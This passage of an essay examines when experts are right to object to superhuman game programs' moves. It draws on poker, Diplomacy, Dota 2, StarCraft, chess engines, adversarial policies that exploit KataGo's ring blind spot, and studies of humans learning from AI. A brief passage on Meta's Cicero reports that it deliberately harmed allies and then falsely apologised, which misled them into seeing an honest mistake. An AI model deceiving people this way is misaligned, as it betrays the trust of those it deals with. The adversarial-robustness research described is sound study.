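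AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, because its developers know how likely it was to bluff. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards the program could have held after the same betting, since an opponent who couldn't see the cards would have acted identically. Burch and colleagues report that together these steps cut the number of hands needed more than tenfold. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists tests of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus among AIVAT's main uses.

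AIVAT shows who plays better on average, but not which bets were wrong. It also can't remove the luck in the human players' random choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

### Sound moves that lose at once

Fog of War chess, a variant with hidden information, produces especially clear examples of good decisions that lose. Players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4.

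When Obscuro played 10,000 games against itself, ten ended within six moves a side. In each, one player didn't block an attack on its king by a queen it couldn't see. In one opening, White usually develops a knight but occasionally makes this queen attack instead. No move protects both Black's king and a threatened pawn, so if Black always guarded the king, White could win the pawn. Black therefore sometimes leaves the king exposed and occasionally loses immediately. Zhang and Sandholm think that most or all of these ten games were consistent with perfect play, since "bluffs must sometimes get called", but they haven't proved it.

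### An opening that an expert won't copy

In Diplomacy, players command the European powers before the First World War. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, so they rely on others to keep their promises. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program from Meta for the version without messages. It was trained to score well while staying fairly close to human play. Two versions of the program entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

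Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, described the style of the Diplomacy program Diplodocus to Dharna and colleagues. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game. Fleets can't really defend Germany's border with France, so its plan to attack Scandinavia depended on France staying away. Most French players did, because they didn't see a Germany with fleets as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could build no new units. It later recaptured its home territory and finished in a very strong position, though one game is little evidence of how often the idea works.

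Zijlstra has adopted part of this approach. When under attack, he now heads for safer areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of defending his home territory first. He still won't play the full German opening, although he suspects it would raise his average score. He finds it "uncomfortably committal" and hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

He also helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the full game with written messages. Its developers designed it not to announce false plans, but it could stay silent. After deliberately making a move that harmed an ally, it would sometimes apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time, and the ally often wrongly accepted the move as an honest mistake.

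### Three grounds for objecting

An expert may object to a move because of a false belief about the game, such as that limping in poker always loses or that huge bets are a sign of weak play. Calculation can refute such beliefs, and so can the results of a large enough number of hands with the effect of luck removed.

Zijlstra refuses to copy the German opening mainly because of a different attitude to risk. Suppose a cautious opening always scores 30 points, while a committed one scores 70 half the time and nothing otherwise. The committed opening has the higher average, 35 against 30, and is better in a long league that adds up the points. In a single game where 25 points are enough to qualify, the cautious opening is better. Further analysis of the game cannot settle this disagreement until the players agree on what they are trying to achieve.

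Experts may also object that a strategy works only against particular opponents. Diplodocus's Germany succeeded largely because French players left it alone, and it might do much worse once they learned to attack. Its good results don't rule this out, so testing it would require games against people who know the opening. Overbetting at the right ratio is less open to this objection, because an equilibrium strategy in two-player poker doesn't depend on the opponent's mistakes.

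An equilibrium move can also be the wrong choice against a particular opponent. In one Fog of War endgame, Obscuro was slightly behind and found a rook sacrifice that won immediately half the time and otherwise left it much worse off. Zhang and Sandholm think the sacrifice is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but they suggest that a patient player would probably beat a weak opponent more often by playing on normally.

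### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

These grounds are harder to tell apart in video games, where a strategy also depends on how well the player can carry it out. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In an exhibition against strong human players in August 2018, it estimated a 95% chance of winning the first game once both sides had chosen their heroes, while human observers thought the teams were about even. It won that game and the next. In the third, the audience chose weak heroes for it, and it lost after estimating its chance of winning at 2.9%.

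Three games are too few to check such forecasts, and the observers may have been right about the heroes. The program's estimates came from games against itself, so a team that suited its fast, coordinated attacks could be a strong favourite when the program played it but only average for humans. OpenAI Five was also not yet superhuman, and it lost to professional teams later that month. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. It readily paid to bring dead heroes back early in the game, which players had tended to consider wasteful. Some commentators credit it with making this more common among professionals.

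DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each at the strategy game StarCraft II, in matches DeepMind revealed in January 2019. AlphaStar built more workers than players thought a base could use efficiently. Once about 16 workers are gathering minerals at a base, each additional one brings in little. But the extra workers replace those lost in raids and can move straight to a new base, and some professionals later began to build extra workers too.

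If players objected that the extra workers were a waste, they may have overlooked these benefits. But AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once and control its units with unusual precision, so its wins don't show how much the workers contributed. One of the two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat a version that had to move its view around the map as a person does. A later version ranked above 99.8% of active players but still below the very best.

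## When the expert is right and the program is wrong

Experts are sometimes right to call a superhuman program's move a mistake. The best-documented case involves KataGo, the Go program whose evaluation helped to show that AlphaGo's move 37 was sound. KataGo normally beats any professional, but in one kind of position it makes errors that a player with a few months' experience might avoid.

### Rings of stones

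A Go player captures a group of stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. When two groups surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first usually dies, so players count them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo badly misjudges a group that closes into a ring. The opponent leaves a few apparently lost stones in KataGo's area, KataGo surrounds them, and the opponent slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost.

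David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that information about liberties travels through the network from stone to stone and that the network doesn't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. This is only a hypothesis, but the ring itself clearly matters. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring. The change affected the score by at most a point and did not alter which groups could survive or which moves were best, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

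The researchers trained a second program to play against KataGo. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo's policy without search. KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it runs 4,096 simulations per move, but the second program still won 97% of 1,000 games at that setting. KataGo lost 72% of 50 games even with 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer.

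The winning program plays Go at a novice's level. It was ranked at about 17 kyu on an online server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

KataGo lost about 97 in 100 games against this opponent. For most of a losing game, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the opponent captured the ring.

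A Go expert on the team went through one of these games in detail. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and he agreed with it because the opponent had opened with poor moves. At about move 74, the opponent began to surround the ring. KataGo could have saved it at any point until move 189 and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that the saving moves would be trivial for any human of KataGo's usual strength, and that even someone who had played for a few months might find them.

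He knew how the game ended and what to look for, which made the danger easier to see. The last chance to save the ring also came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in a sample of 25 losses, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 losses by a version with 10 million simulations. A spectator therefore has to read ahead a little, though the sequences are fairly straightforward.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

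The expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method by studying the attacking program's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program available on the server at the time. He also won after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

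Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero, a separate program, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other people used the same idea against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. According to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a middling amateur ranked 5 kyu also reported success. If a commentator had used one of these programs to check an objection to KataGo's play, both programs might well have been wrong in the same way.

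None of these people were better at ordinary Go than the professionals KataGo beats. They knew about one weakness and steered the game towards it. Nobody seems to have exploited this weakness in the three years after KataGo's release in 2019, although many professionals used the program to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues didn't know about it either until their program found it. Rings are rare in normal play, so experts who could have recognised the error had almost no chance to see it.

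### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022 Wu began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of KataGo's training games, initially 0.08%. By May 2023 the original attacking program no longer won any of 400 games against KataGo with search. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Attackers trained against each defence beat all three.

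| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, same defence | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
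| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differed, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. Wang and colleagues stopped training their attacker in 2023 because of a conference deadline. The defences seem to have made attacks harder, but one defence also weakened the network's play. After its nine rounds of training, the defended network lost 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 version.

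All but one of the new attacks used rings of slightly different shapes. The exception, against the December 2023 network, won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo apparently played as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade it. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur could defend against these attacks "virtually 100%" of the time. This is their judgement of how easy the positions are, and they didn't test amateurs. Their definition also makes the human's job easier, because an imagined all-knowing observer picks the moments at which the human takes over from the program. The human gets no hindsight, but doesn't have to work out when to step in. An expert who watches a whole game has to notice the dangerous moment herself, possibly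 while KataGo shows a 99% chance of winning.

It is unclear whether the newest networks still have the flaw. KataGo's training project announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, but the most recent official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The newer networks have had more time to learn about rings, but nearly a year and a half of training on ring positions had not fixed the problem by May 2024, and changing to a transformer didn't fix it either. Shin Jinseo's two wins against KataGo in 2026, with a two-stone handicap, apparently didn't involve rings.

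### Other errors that people can see

Programs like KataGo have had trouble with other things that humans find simple. One is the ladder, a chase across the board in which each side has only one sensible move at every turn. Beginners soon learn to look along the diagonal for a friendly stone that will rescue the fleeing group. Neural networks often misread ladders even with thousands of simulations, so Wu gave KataGo a separate routine for reading them. He also added a routine that counts liberties, because programs occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was about to die.

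Wang and colleagues built an artificial position in which Black wins simply by connecting two black groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played this position against itself, it lost 40% of the games as Black. The researchers suspect that the strategy is hard for KataGo because it requires playing for a long time without a mistake.

Chess players know that engines have a similar weakness in blocked positions. Suppose White has an extra rook, but the pawns are locked together across the whole board and no piece can get through, even by a sacrifice. An engine may score the position as winning for White by several pawns, because it counts the rook and its search finds no line in which the advantage disappears. A person can see that the game will be drawn because the rook has nowhere to go.

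In such a position the engine's evaluation is wrong, but its moves may still be correct. If every move leads to a draw, White loses nothing by shuffling the rook. The mistake that gives up the win comes earlier, when a winning engine lets its opponent block the position because it evaluates the blocked position as still winning. A spectator who objects at that moment may be right, but we can't tell how often this happens from well-known examples of blocked positions, because people chose them as positions where engines fail.

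### Errors that only exact calculation reveals

In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues looked for errors without trying to trick the programs. They compared the chess program Leela's moves with tablebases and, like Anderson and colleagues, counted a move as an error only if it worsened the result.

With its best network of May 2021, Leela was rated 3,062, well above any human. In endings with four pieces it made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than an early network rated 1,717, and searching removed most of the rest. The researchers also sampled about 830,000 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen, leaving out those already lost for the side to move. Leela was much worse at holding the drawn positions than at winning the won ones.

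Haque and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each decision with a score based on the number of moves to checkmate. For a winning move, they counted how long the win would take, and for a drawing move, how long the losing alternatives would take to lose. Even a small search removed every mistake with a score below 35, so the remaining mistakes mostly had consequences many moves later. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. Leela ranked the drawing move first until it had run 12,000 simulations.

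Human experts would probably miss most of Leela's rare errors in these endings too, since Browne and Roycroft struggled with solved endings of comparable difficulty.

For Go, the same group used endgame puzzles from a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. Late in a game, the board can split into regions that no longer affect each other. An exact solver can work out what each region is worth, including the value of moving there first, and combine the results to find perfect play. This is much faster than searching the whole board.

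The researchers took 120 positions in which White should win by half a point. The solver, playing White against KataGo, won all 120 games. KataGo won 109 as White and lost 11. In these games it searched only 100 positions per move, but raising the limit in steps to more than 100,000 improved its results on the puzzles only slightly and inconsistently. In one position KataGo searched up to 200,000 positions without finding the only winning move, and it put White's chance of winning at 30 to 34% when the true figure was 100%.

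Haque and colleagues didn't test people on these puzzles. A professional might spot some of the errors, such as KataGo's tendency to overvalue captures when it plays without search. But in many of the positions, several moves look almost equally valuable and half a point decides the game, so most people would probably need the mathematics too.

### Is a program like a stock market?

The errors in rings and those in solved endings have different implications for an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted on Facebook during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, later published it on its website as a guest post.

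*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) compares finding AlphaGo's mistakes to seeing "an exploitable pattern in S&P 500 price moves" with the naked eye. Share prices are often wrong, in that they later move a long way, but an ordinary investor can't tell in advance whether a price is too high or too low. Similarly, AlphaGo doesn't play perfectly, but Yudkowsky thought professionals couldn't tell where it went wrong. In his view, a player who thinks X is the best move when AlphaGo plays Y should conclude that X is worse than they thought or that Y is better.

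The claim can be written as an inequality. Let $V$ be the true value of a move, let $Y$ be the program's move, and let $X$ be any move that the expert would choose instead. If Yudkowsky is right, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,V(X)-V(Y)\mid \text{everything the expert knows}\,\right]\le 0$$

The expert can't expect to gain by overruling the program, however convincing her reasons seem. Her move may be better in a particular case, but not on average over all the cases that look the same to her.

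Yudkowsky wrote this after the second game and posted it during the third. After AlphaGo collapsed in game 4, he added a note saying that the collapse had at least partly invalidated his argument. He now thought that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for humans to understand but a few really were stupid. He still thought the argument applied to chess engines "without amendment".

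KataGo's errors with rings clearly violate the inequality. When a ring is in danger and KataGo plays elsewhere, someone who knows about the flaw can expect to gain almost the whole game by saving the ring. Pelrine's wins show that knowing about the flaw is enough to beat KataGo repeatedly. KataGo is considerably stronger than the version of AlphaGo that played Lee, so Yudkowsky's explanation that AlphaGo was still immature doesn't fully account for such errors.

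The comparison with markets fails partly because markets have a way of correcting errors that game programs lack. An investor who notices that a share is too cheap buys it, which raises the price, so obvious bargains tend to disappear. KataGo doesn't change when a spectator notices its mistake. The nearest equivalent is its training, in which it plays against a copy of itself that could punish its errors. But both copies have the same blind spot, so neither tries to capture the other's rings. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing against an equal opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration.

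The other errors fit Yudkowsky's argument much better. Leela makes mistakes in solved endings, but an expert who tried to correct them by eye would probably make more mistakes than she fixed. The history of the ring flaw also supports him to some extent, because professionals studied KataGo's games closely for three years and apparently did not find it. An expert who disagrees with KataGo in a normal position, with no particular reason to suspect a blind spot, should probably assume she has missed something.

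For chess, "without amendment" is too strong if it covers evaluations, since people can recognise some blocked positions that engines overrate. But Yudkowsky was mainly talking about moves, and there is less evidence that the phrase is too strong for those. The argument can also fail in any game if a bug chooses the move, as when Deep Blue played a random one, because the move then doesn't reflect the program's search.

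An expert who suspects an error can sometimes test it by giving the program more time. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to save a ring. At 50,000 simulations it ranked a correct move first in five, and at 500,000 in eight. But in five positions from games against a better-trained attacker, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations. If the program switches moves after a longer search, that is good evidence for the expert's objection, but if it doesn't, she may still be right and should then try to play out the refutation herself.

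### How often an objection is correct

Suppose a program again gets 20 of 1,000 moves wrong, but the expert now objects to 60% of the wrong moves and 10% of the right ones. She makes 12 correct objections and 98 mistaken ones, so 11% of her objections are correct.

Now suppose the program is weaker and 200 of its 1,000 moves are wrong. The same expert makes 120 correct objections and 80 mistaken ones, so 60% of her objections are correct, even though she hasn't become any better at judging moves.

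In general, if $p$ is the share of moves that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong moves she objects to, and $f$ the share of right moves she objects to, the chance that an objection is correct is

$$\frac{ph}{ph+(1-p)f}$$

If an expert rejects 60% of the program's wrong moves and 10% of its correct ones, her rejections are right more than half the time only if the program gets more than one move in seven wrong. A superhuman program presumably makes serious mistakes much less often than that.

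### When a doubtful objection is worth acting on

Whether to act on an objection also depends on how much a correct objection gains and a mistaken one loses. Suppose that replacing a right move with the expert's choice lowers the win probability by 0.5 percentage points on average, because there is usually another move that is nearly as good, while correcting a wrong move raises it by 10 points. If the expert overrules the program every time she objects, she gains 120 points from her 12 correct objections and loses 49 from the 98 mistaken ones. Her net gain over the 1,000 moves is 71 points, even though about eight in nine of her objections were mistaken.

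If $C$ is the cost of overruling a right move and $G$ the gain from correcting a wrong one, it pays to act when the chance that the objection is correct is greater than

$$\frac{C}{C+G}$$

Here that is 0.5/10.5, or just under 5%, and 11% of her objections are correct. By Yudkowsky's standard, she has found a mispriced index, even though most of her individual objections are mistaken.

This result depends heavily on the assumed losses. If overruling a right move loses more than about 1.2 points on average, she loses points overall by acting on every objection. That could easily happen in sharp positions, where only one move may avoid losing the game. The calculation also assumes that she always knows what to play instead, which is a serious problem because spotting a bad move is easier than finding a good one. If her replacement fixes the error only 40% of the time and otherwise changes nothing,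 her gain falls to 48 points, slightly less than she loses by overruling right moves.

She can do better by considering the kind of position. Suppose that 45 of the 1,000 moves, including 15 of the 20 errors, come in positions that the program is known to handle badly, such as those with threatened rings. Suppose also that her rates of objection are the same in these positions as in others.

| Positions | Moves | Wrong moves | Correct objections | Mistaken objections | Net gain from acting on all |
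|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weak spots | 45 | 15 | 9 | 3 | +88.5 |
| All others | 955 | 5 | 3 | 95 | −17.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 98 | +71 |

Three quarters of her objections are correct in the weak spots, but only 3% are correct elsewhere, where she loses by acting on them. She would do best to overrule the program in the weak spots and defer to it everywhere else. But nobody could have followed this policy for rings before 2022, because nobody knew they were a weak spot.

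### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers have measured something like $p$, the program's error rate, but only where exact answers exist. Haque and colleagues counted Leela's mistakes in small endings, and 11 lost games out of 120 give a rough idea of KataGo's reliability in hard endgame puzzles. But the KataGo figure counts lost games, not errors per move, and a book of difficult puzzles is not a fair sample of Go endgames. KataGo's losses to attacking programs don't provide a rate for ordinary play, because those programs deliberately create positions that it misjudges. For whole games of chess or Go, an error rate has to come from another engine.

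None of the studies described so far measured $h$ or $f$, the rates at which experts object to wrong and right moves. Pelrine's 14 wins show that he could exploit errors he knew about, but he wasn't judging a mix of right and wrong moves. Anderson and colleagues measured how often players blunder in solved chess endings, but choosing a move is a different skill from judging someone else's.

The amounts lost are easier to estimate, at least with an engine, since they are just the average loss per move. The 10 points in the example would be far too low for a ring, where one wrong move can turn a certain win into a certain loss.

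When errors are rare, $f$ probably matters more than the other unmeasured rate. If the expert in the first example caught all 20 wrong moves instead of 12, the share of her objections that are correct would rise from 11% to 17%. If she still caught 12 but objected to 5% of right moves instead of 10%, the share would rise to 20%. Researchers could measure $f$ from the recorded commentaries on AlphaGo's games, for example.

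## How experts come to recognise machine moves

Experts can overcome a mistaken objection to a machine's move. Backgammon experts gave up slotting within about three years of seeing TD-Gammon's analysis, and Go professionals now play moves they would have rejected before 2016. They may understand why these moves are good, or they may only be copying a stronger player. We can't tell which from familiar positions, because a player would choose the same move either way. We can tell from positions the program never demonstrated, where a player who understands the move can judge whether it still works.

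### The invasion at the 3-3 point

Go players usually begin in the corners, often with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from each edge. This stone doesn't fully secure the corner, because the opponent can play diagonally behind it, on the 3-3 point, and normally survive there. In return, the owner of the 4-4 stone can build a wall around the outside.

Before AlphaGo, teachers warned against invading this way early in the game. The invader took a small corner, while the opponent got a wall that would help them across a nearly empty board. Players usually waited until other stones nearby had made the wall less useful.

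AlphaGo Master invaded at the 3-3 point within the first few moves in some of its online games around New Year 2017. Professionals began trying the early invasion that year, and by 2018 it was a standard opening move.

The old objection to the early invasion depended partly on the moves players expected to follow. After invading, they usually added an exchange on the second line that gained a little territory but made the opponent's wall solid. AlphaGo often left this exchange out, so the wall kept weaknesses that AlphaGo could attack later. The experts may well have been right that the early invasion was bad when followed by the exchange. Judging the invasion required knowing the moves after it, as with the two checkmates that begin with the same queen move.

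The invasion is easy to copy, but it is harder to know when the wall is worth more than the corner. The move's popularity doesn't show how many players can judge this.

### Seeing the moves and seeing the analysis

From March 2016, professionals could replay AlphaGo's games but had to guess why it chose its moves. Leela Zero, a program anyone could download, appeared on 25 October 2017. It showed the moves it had evaluated, its estimated chance of winning after each one, and the sequence of moves it predicted would follow.

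Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the time between these two events to separate the effect of seeing a program's moves from the effect of seeing its analysis. They used Leela Zero to calculate the move loss for 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The average loss was 3.52 percentage points of win probability, but half of the moves lost less than 1.7.

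The average loss fell only slightly after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. It fell much further after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves. After those moves, the curves for the periods before and after the release overlap.

Military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and players had little access to Go programs while serving. Their average loss stayed about the same after Leela Zero appeared, while other players' average loss fell.

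Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the analysis and not from the moves alone. This is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out other explanations. Players in the army also had less time to practise, and they took part in tournaments at most once a month, so their averages are less precise. Everyone else may have needed more than nineteen months to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. Leela Zero was also both one of the programs players could learn from and the standard used to measure their progress, so a player who copied one of its mistakes would appear to have improved.

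The 3-3 invasion spread during 2017, largely before professionals could consult Leela Zero. Seeing a program's moves was evidently enough to change what professionals played, even if it did little to improve the average quality of their moves.

Treacy (2025) reports in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* that a separate analysis of nearly 750,000 moves also found that professionals made better decisions when they used strategies a program suggested.

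### New moves and better moves

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. This time KataGo evaluated the moves, using 10,000 simulated continuations for each. The quality of a move was 100 minus its loss in percentage points, so a move as good as KataGo's choice scored 100. The analysis covered only the first 60 moves of each game. Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017.

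They also measured how early each game became new. If the first nine moves of a game had occurred before but the sequence of ten had not, then move 10 was the novel move, and the game's novelty was

$$60 - 10 = 50$$

Novelty fell slowly over the decades, as expected when a growing record of games leaves fewer sequences untried. It jumped after the programs arrived. Shin and colleagues then compared the novel move in each game with all the other moves. Their regression gives the following averages, in percentage points relative to familiar moves played before the programs arrived.

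| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as familiar ones, but they were still slightly worse. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves now contributed more to good decisions than familiar moves did, which is true only of how much the moves improved.

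The improvement per move is small, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points on each adds up to about 18 percentage points of win probability. The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale, a critic of the study, gives figures in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that allow a rough conversion to territory. On an empty board, the critic's engine gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 extra points and 44% with 6.5, so one point of territory is worth about 16 percentage points. By this conversion, professionals now lose a little over one point less territory in the opening than they used to. That matters in a close game, but their opponents have improved about as much.

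### Could it all be memory?

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had just memorised the programs' moves. Move quality still rose when they excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had become new by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice improved too. The researchers also added 600,000 moves by a program to the older record, so that human moves repeating them would no longer count as novel, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

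The critic argues that these tests check for the wrong kind of memory. Go players memorise sequences for a corner or a side rather than whole boards, and these sequences hardly affect each other early on. If players knew 50 sequences for a corner, they could combine them in four corners in over six million ways, and most of the resulting boards would be new. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's own games, the position became new at move 7, but up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for the local position. The critic estimates making only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

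The test that excludes KataGo's first choices has a similar problem. In the opening, more than ten moves are often about equally good, and strong players know many of them. A player may have memorised both the program's first choice and its third.

These objections largely invalidate the tests, but they don't show that all the improvement came from memory. In the 2021 data, the improvement covered each player's first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 of the game, whereas the critic says it stops at move 60. Fights in different parts of the board have often begun to affect each other by move 100, so memorised corner sequences are a less convincing explanation for the later part of the improvement.

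The lack of improvement after that is also hard to interpret, because lost points hardly change the win probability once a game is nearly decided. Players could have become better at saving points late in the game without much effect on this measure. Analysing those moves in points would help settle this.

Professionals now train by replicating moves that AI programs suggest, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, and the top-ranked player Shin Jinseo matches the AI's choices over 37% of the time. That rate is not clear evidence of much copying, because professionals' moves since 1950 matched KataGo's about 40% of the time in the first 60 moves. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, and neither measures whether a player understands a move.

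### Elite chess players

*Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalić and Vaci, 2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players over four decades and found two periods of substantial improvement. The first came in the late 1990s, with personal computers and the internet, and the second in the late 2010s, with engines based on deep neural networks. The first change influenced younger players more, while adult players gained considerably from the second.

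The first improvement came before engines were definitively superhuman. Players then also gained easy access to other people's games and to opponents around the world, so advice from a stronger player can't be the whole explanation. The second improvement is more surprising, because by then grandmasters had worked with superhuman engines for about a decade. They may have learned something from the neural networks that they hadn't learned from the older engines, although the timing alone doesn't establish this.

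### Change before the machines

Go openings also changed a great deal before any program played well. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, traced them through more than 118,000 professional games played over more than four centuries. Beheim found a sharp rise in new openings in the early twentieth century and a loss of variety during the Cold War. Openings began to change faster again with the arrival of the internet and programs like AlphaGo.

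A move can therefore become popular among professionals without a machine recommending it, and its popularity doesn't show that it is better. The recent changes differ because move quality, at least as the engines measure it, rose along with novelty.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied play beyond the opening. They measured tension, meaning how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other, over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026.

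To calculate a position's tension, the researchers divide it into groups of stones and contested areas. KataGo estimates who will own each point, first in the actual position and then after the player to move adds a stone at a random place. If the extra stone changes the prospects of a group and a nearby area together, the researchers link the two. They repeat this with many random stones, put the strengths of all the links into a matrix and take its largest eigenvalue as the tension.

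If two groups share a link of strength 1, the tension is 1. It stays at 1 if the board has three such pairs that don't affect each other, but rises to 2 if three groups all depend on each other with the same strength. The measure therefore responds to fights that a player can't consider one at a time.

Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Games since 2016 come close to those Leela Zero plays with a small search.

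This timing does not fully support the study's title. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's match, when the best programs were still far weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincided with advances in computer Go, but other changes in professional play could explain it just as well. AlphaGo may have accelerated an existing trend.

High tension alone isn't a sign of skill. Random moves produce more of it than professionals' moves do for most of the game, and beginners produce more than masters because they leave weak groups all over the board. Professionals' errors in balanced positions also become more frequent through the late middle game, while engines' errors stay rare. Professionals seem to have learned to enter the kinds of positions that programs play well, but not to play them as well as the programs do.

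### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

All these studies observed players who chose for themselves what to learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to teach grandmasters specific ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess.

The researchers first looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably involved something the program had learned late in its training.

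In each position they ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line it chose with worse lines it had considered. As the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. The researchers looked for a direction in this space of numbers that separated the good line from the bad one at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

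Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's numbers after $t$ moves of the chosen line and a worse line, respectively, and $v$ is the direction that represents the idea. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps most of those entries at zero. For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the directions they found were unsuitable for teaching, so they filtered them in two stages. In the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the idea a direction represented. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept the direction only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the directions.

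The second stage was meant to remove ideas that people already had. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. They kept an idea only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both stages.

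The second filter tests novelty only indirectly, because a direction that is less common in human games may still represent an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, which covered three or four ideas with four puzzles each. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and main continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same ideas.

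| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 to 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 to 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 to 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 to 7 of 16 |

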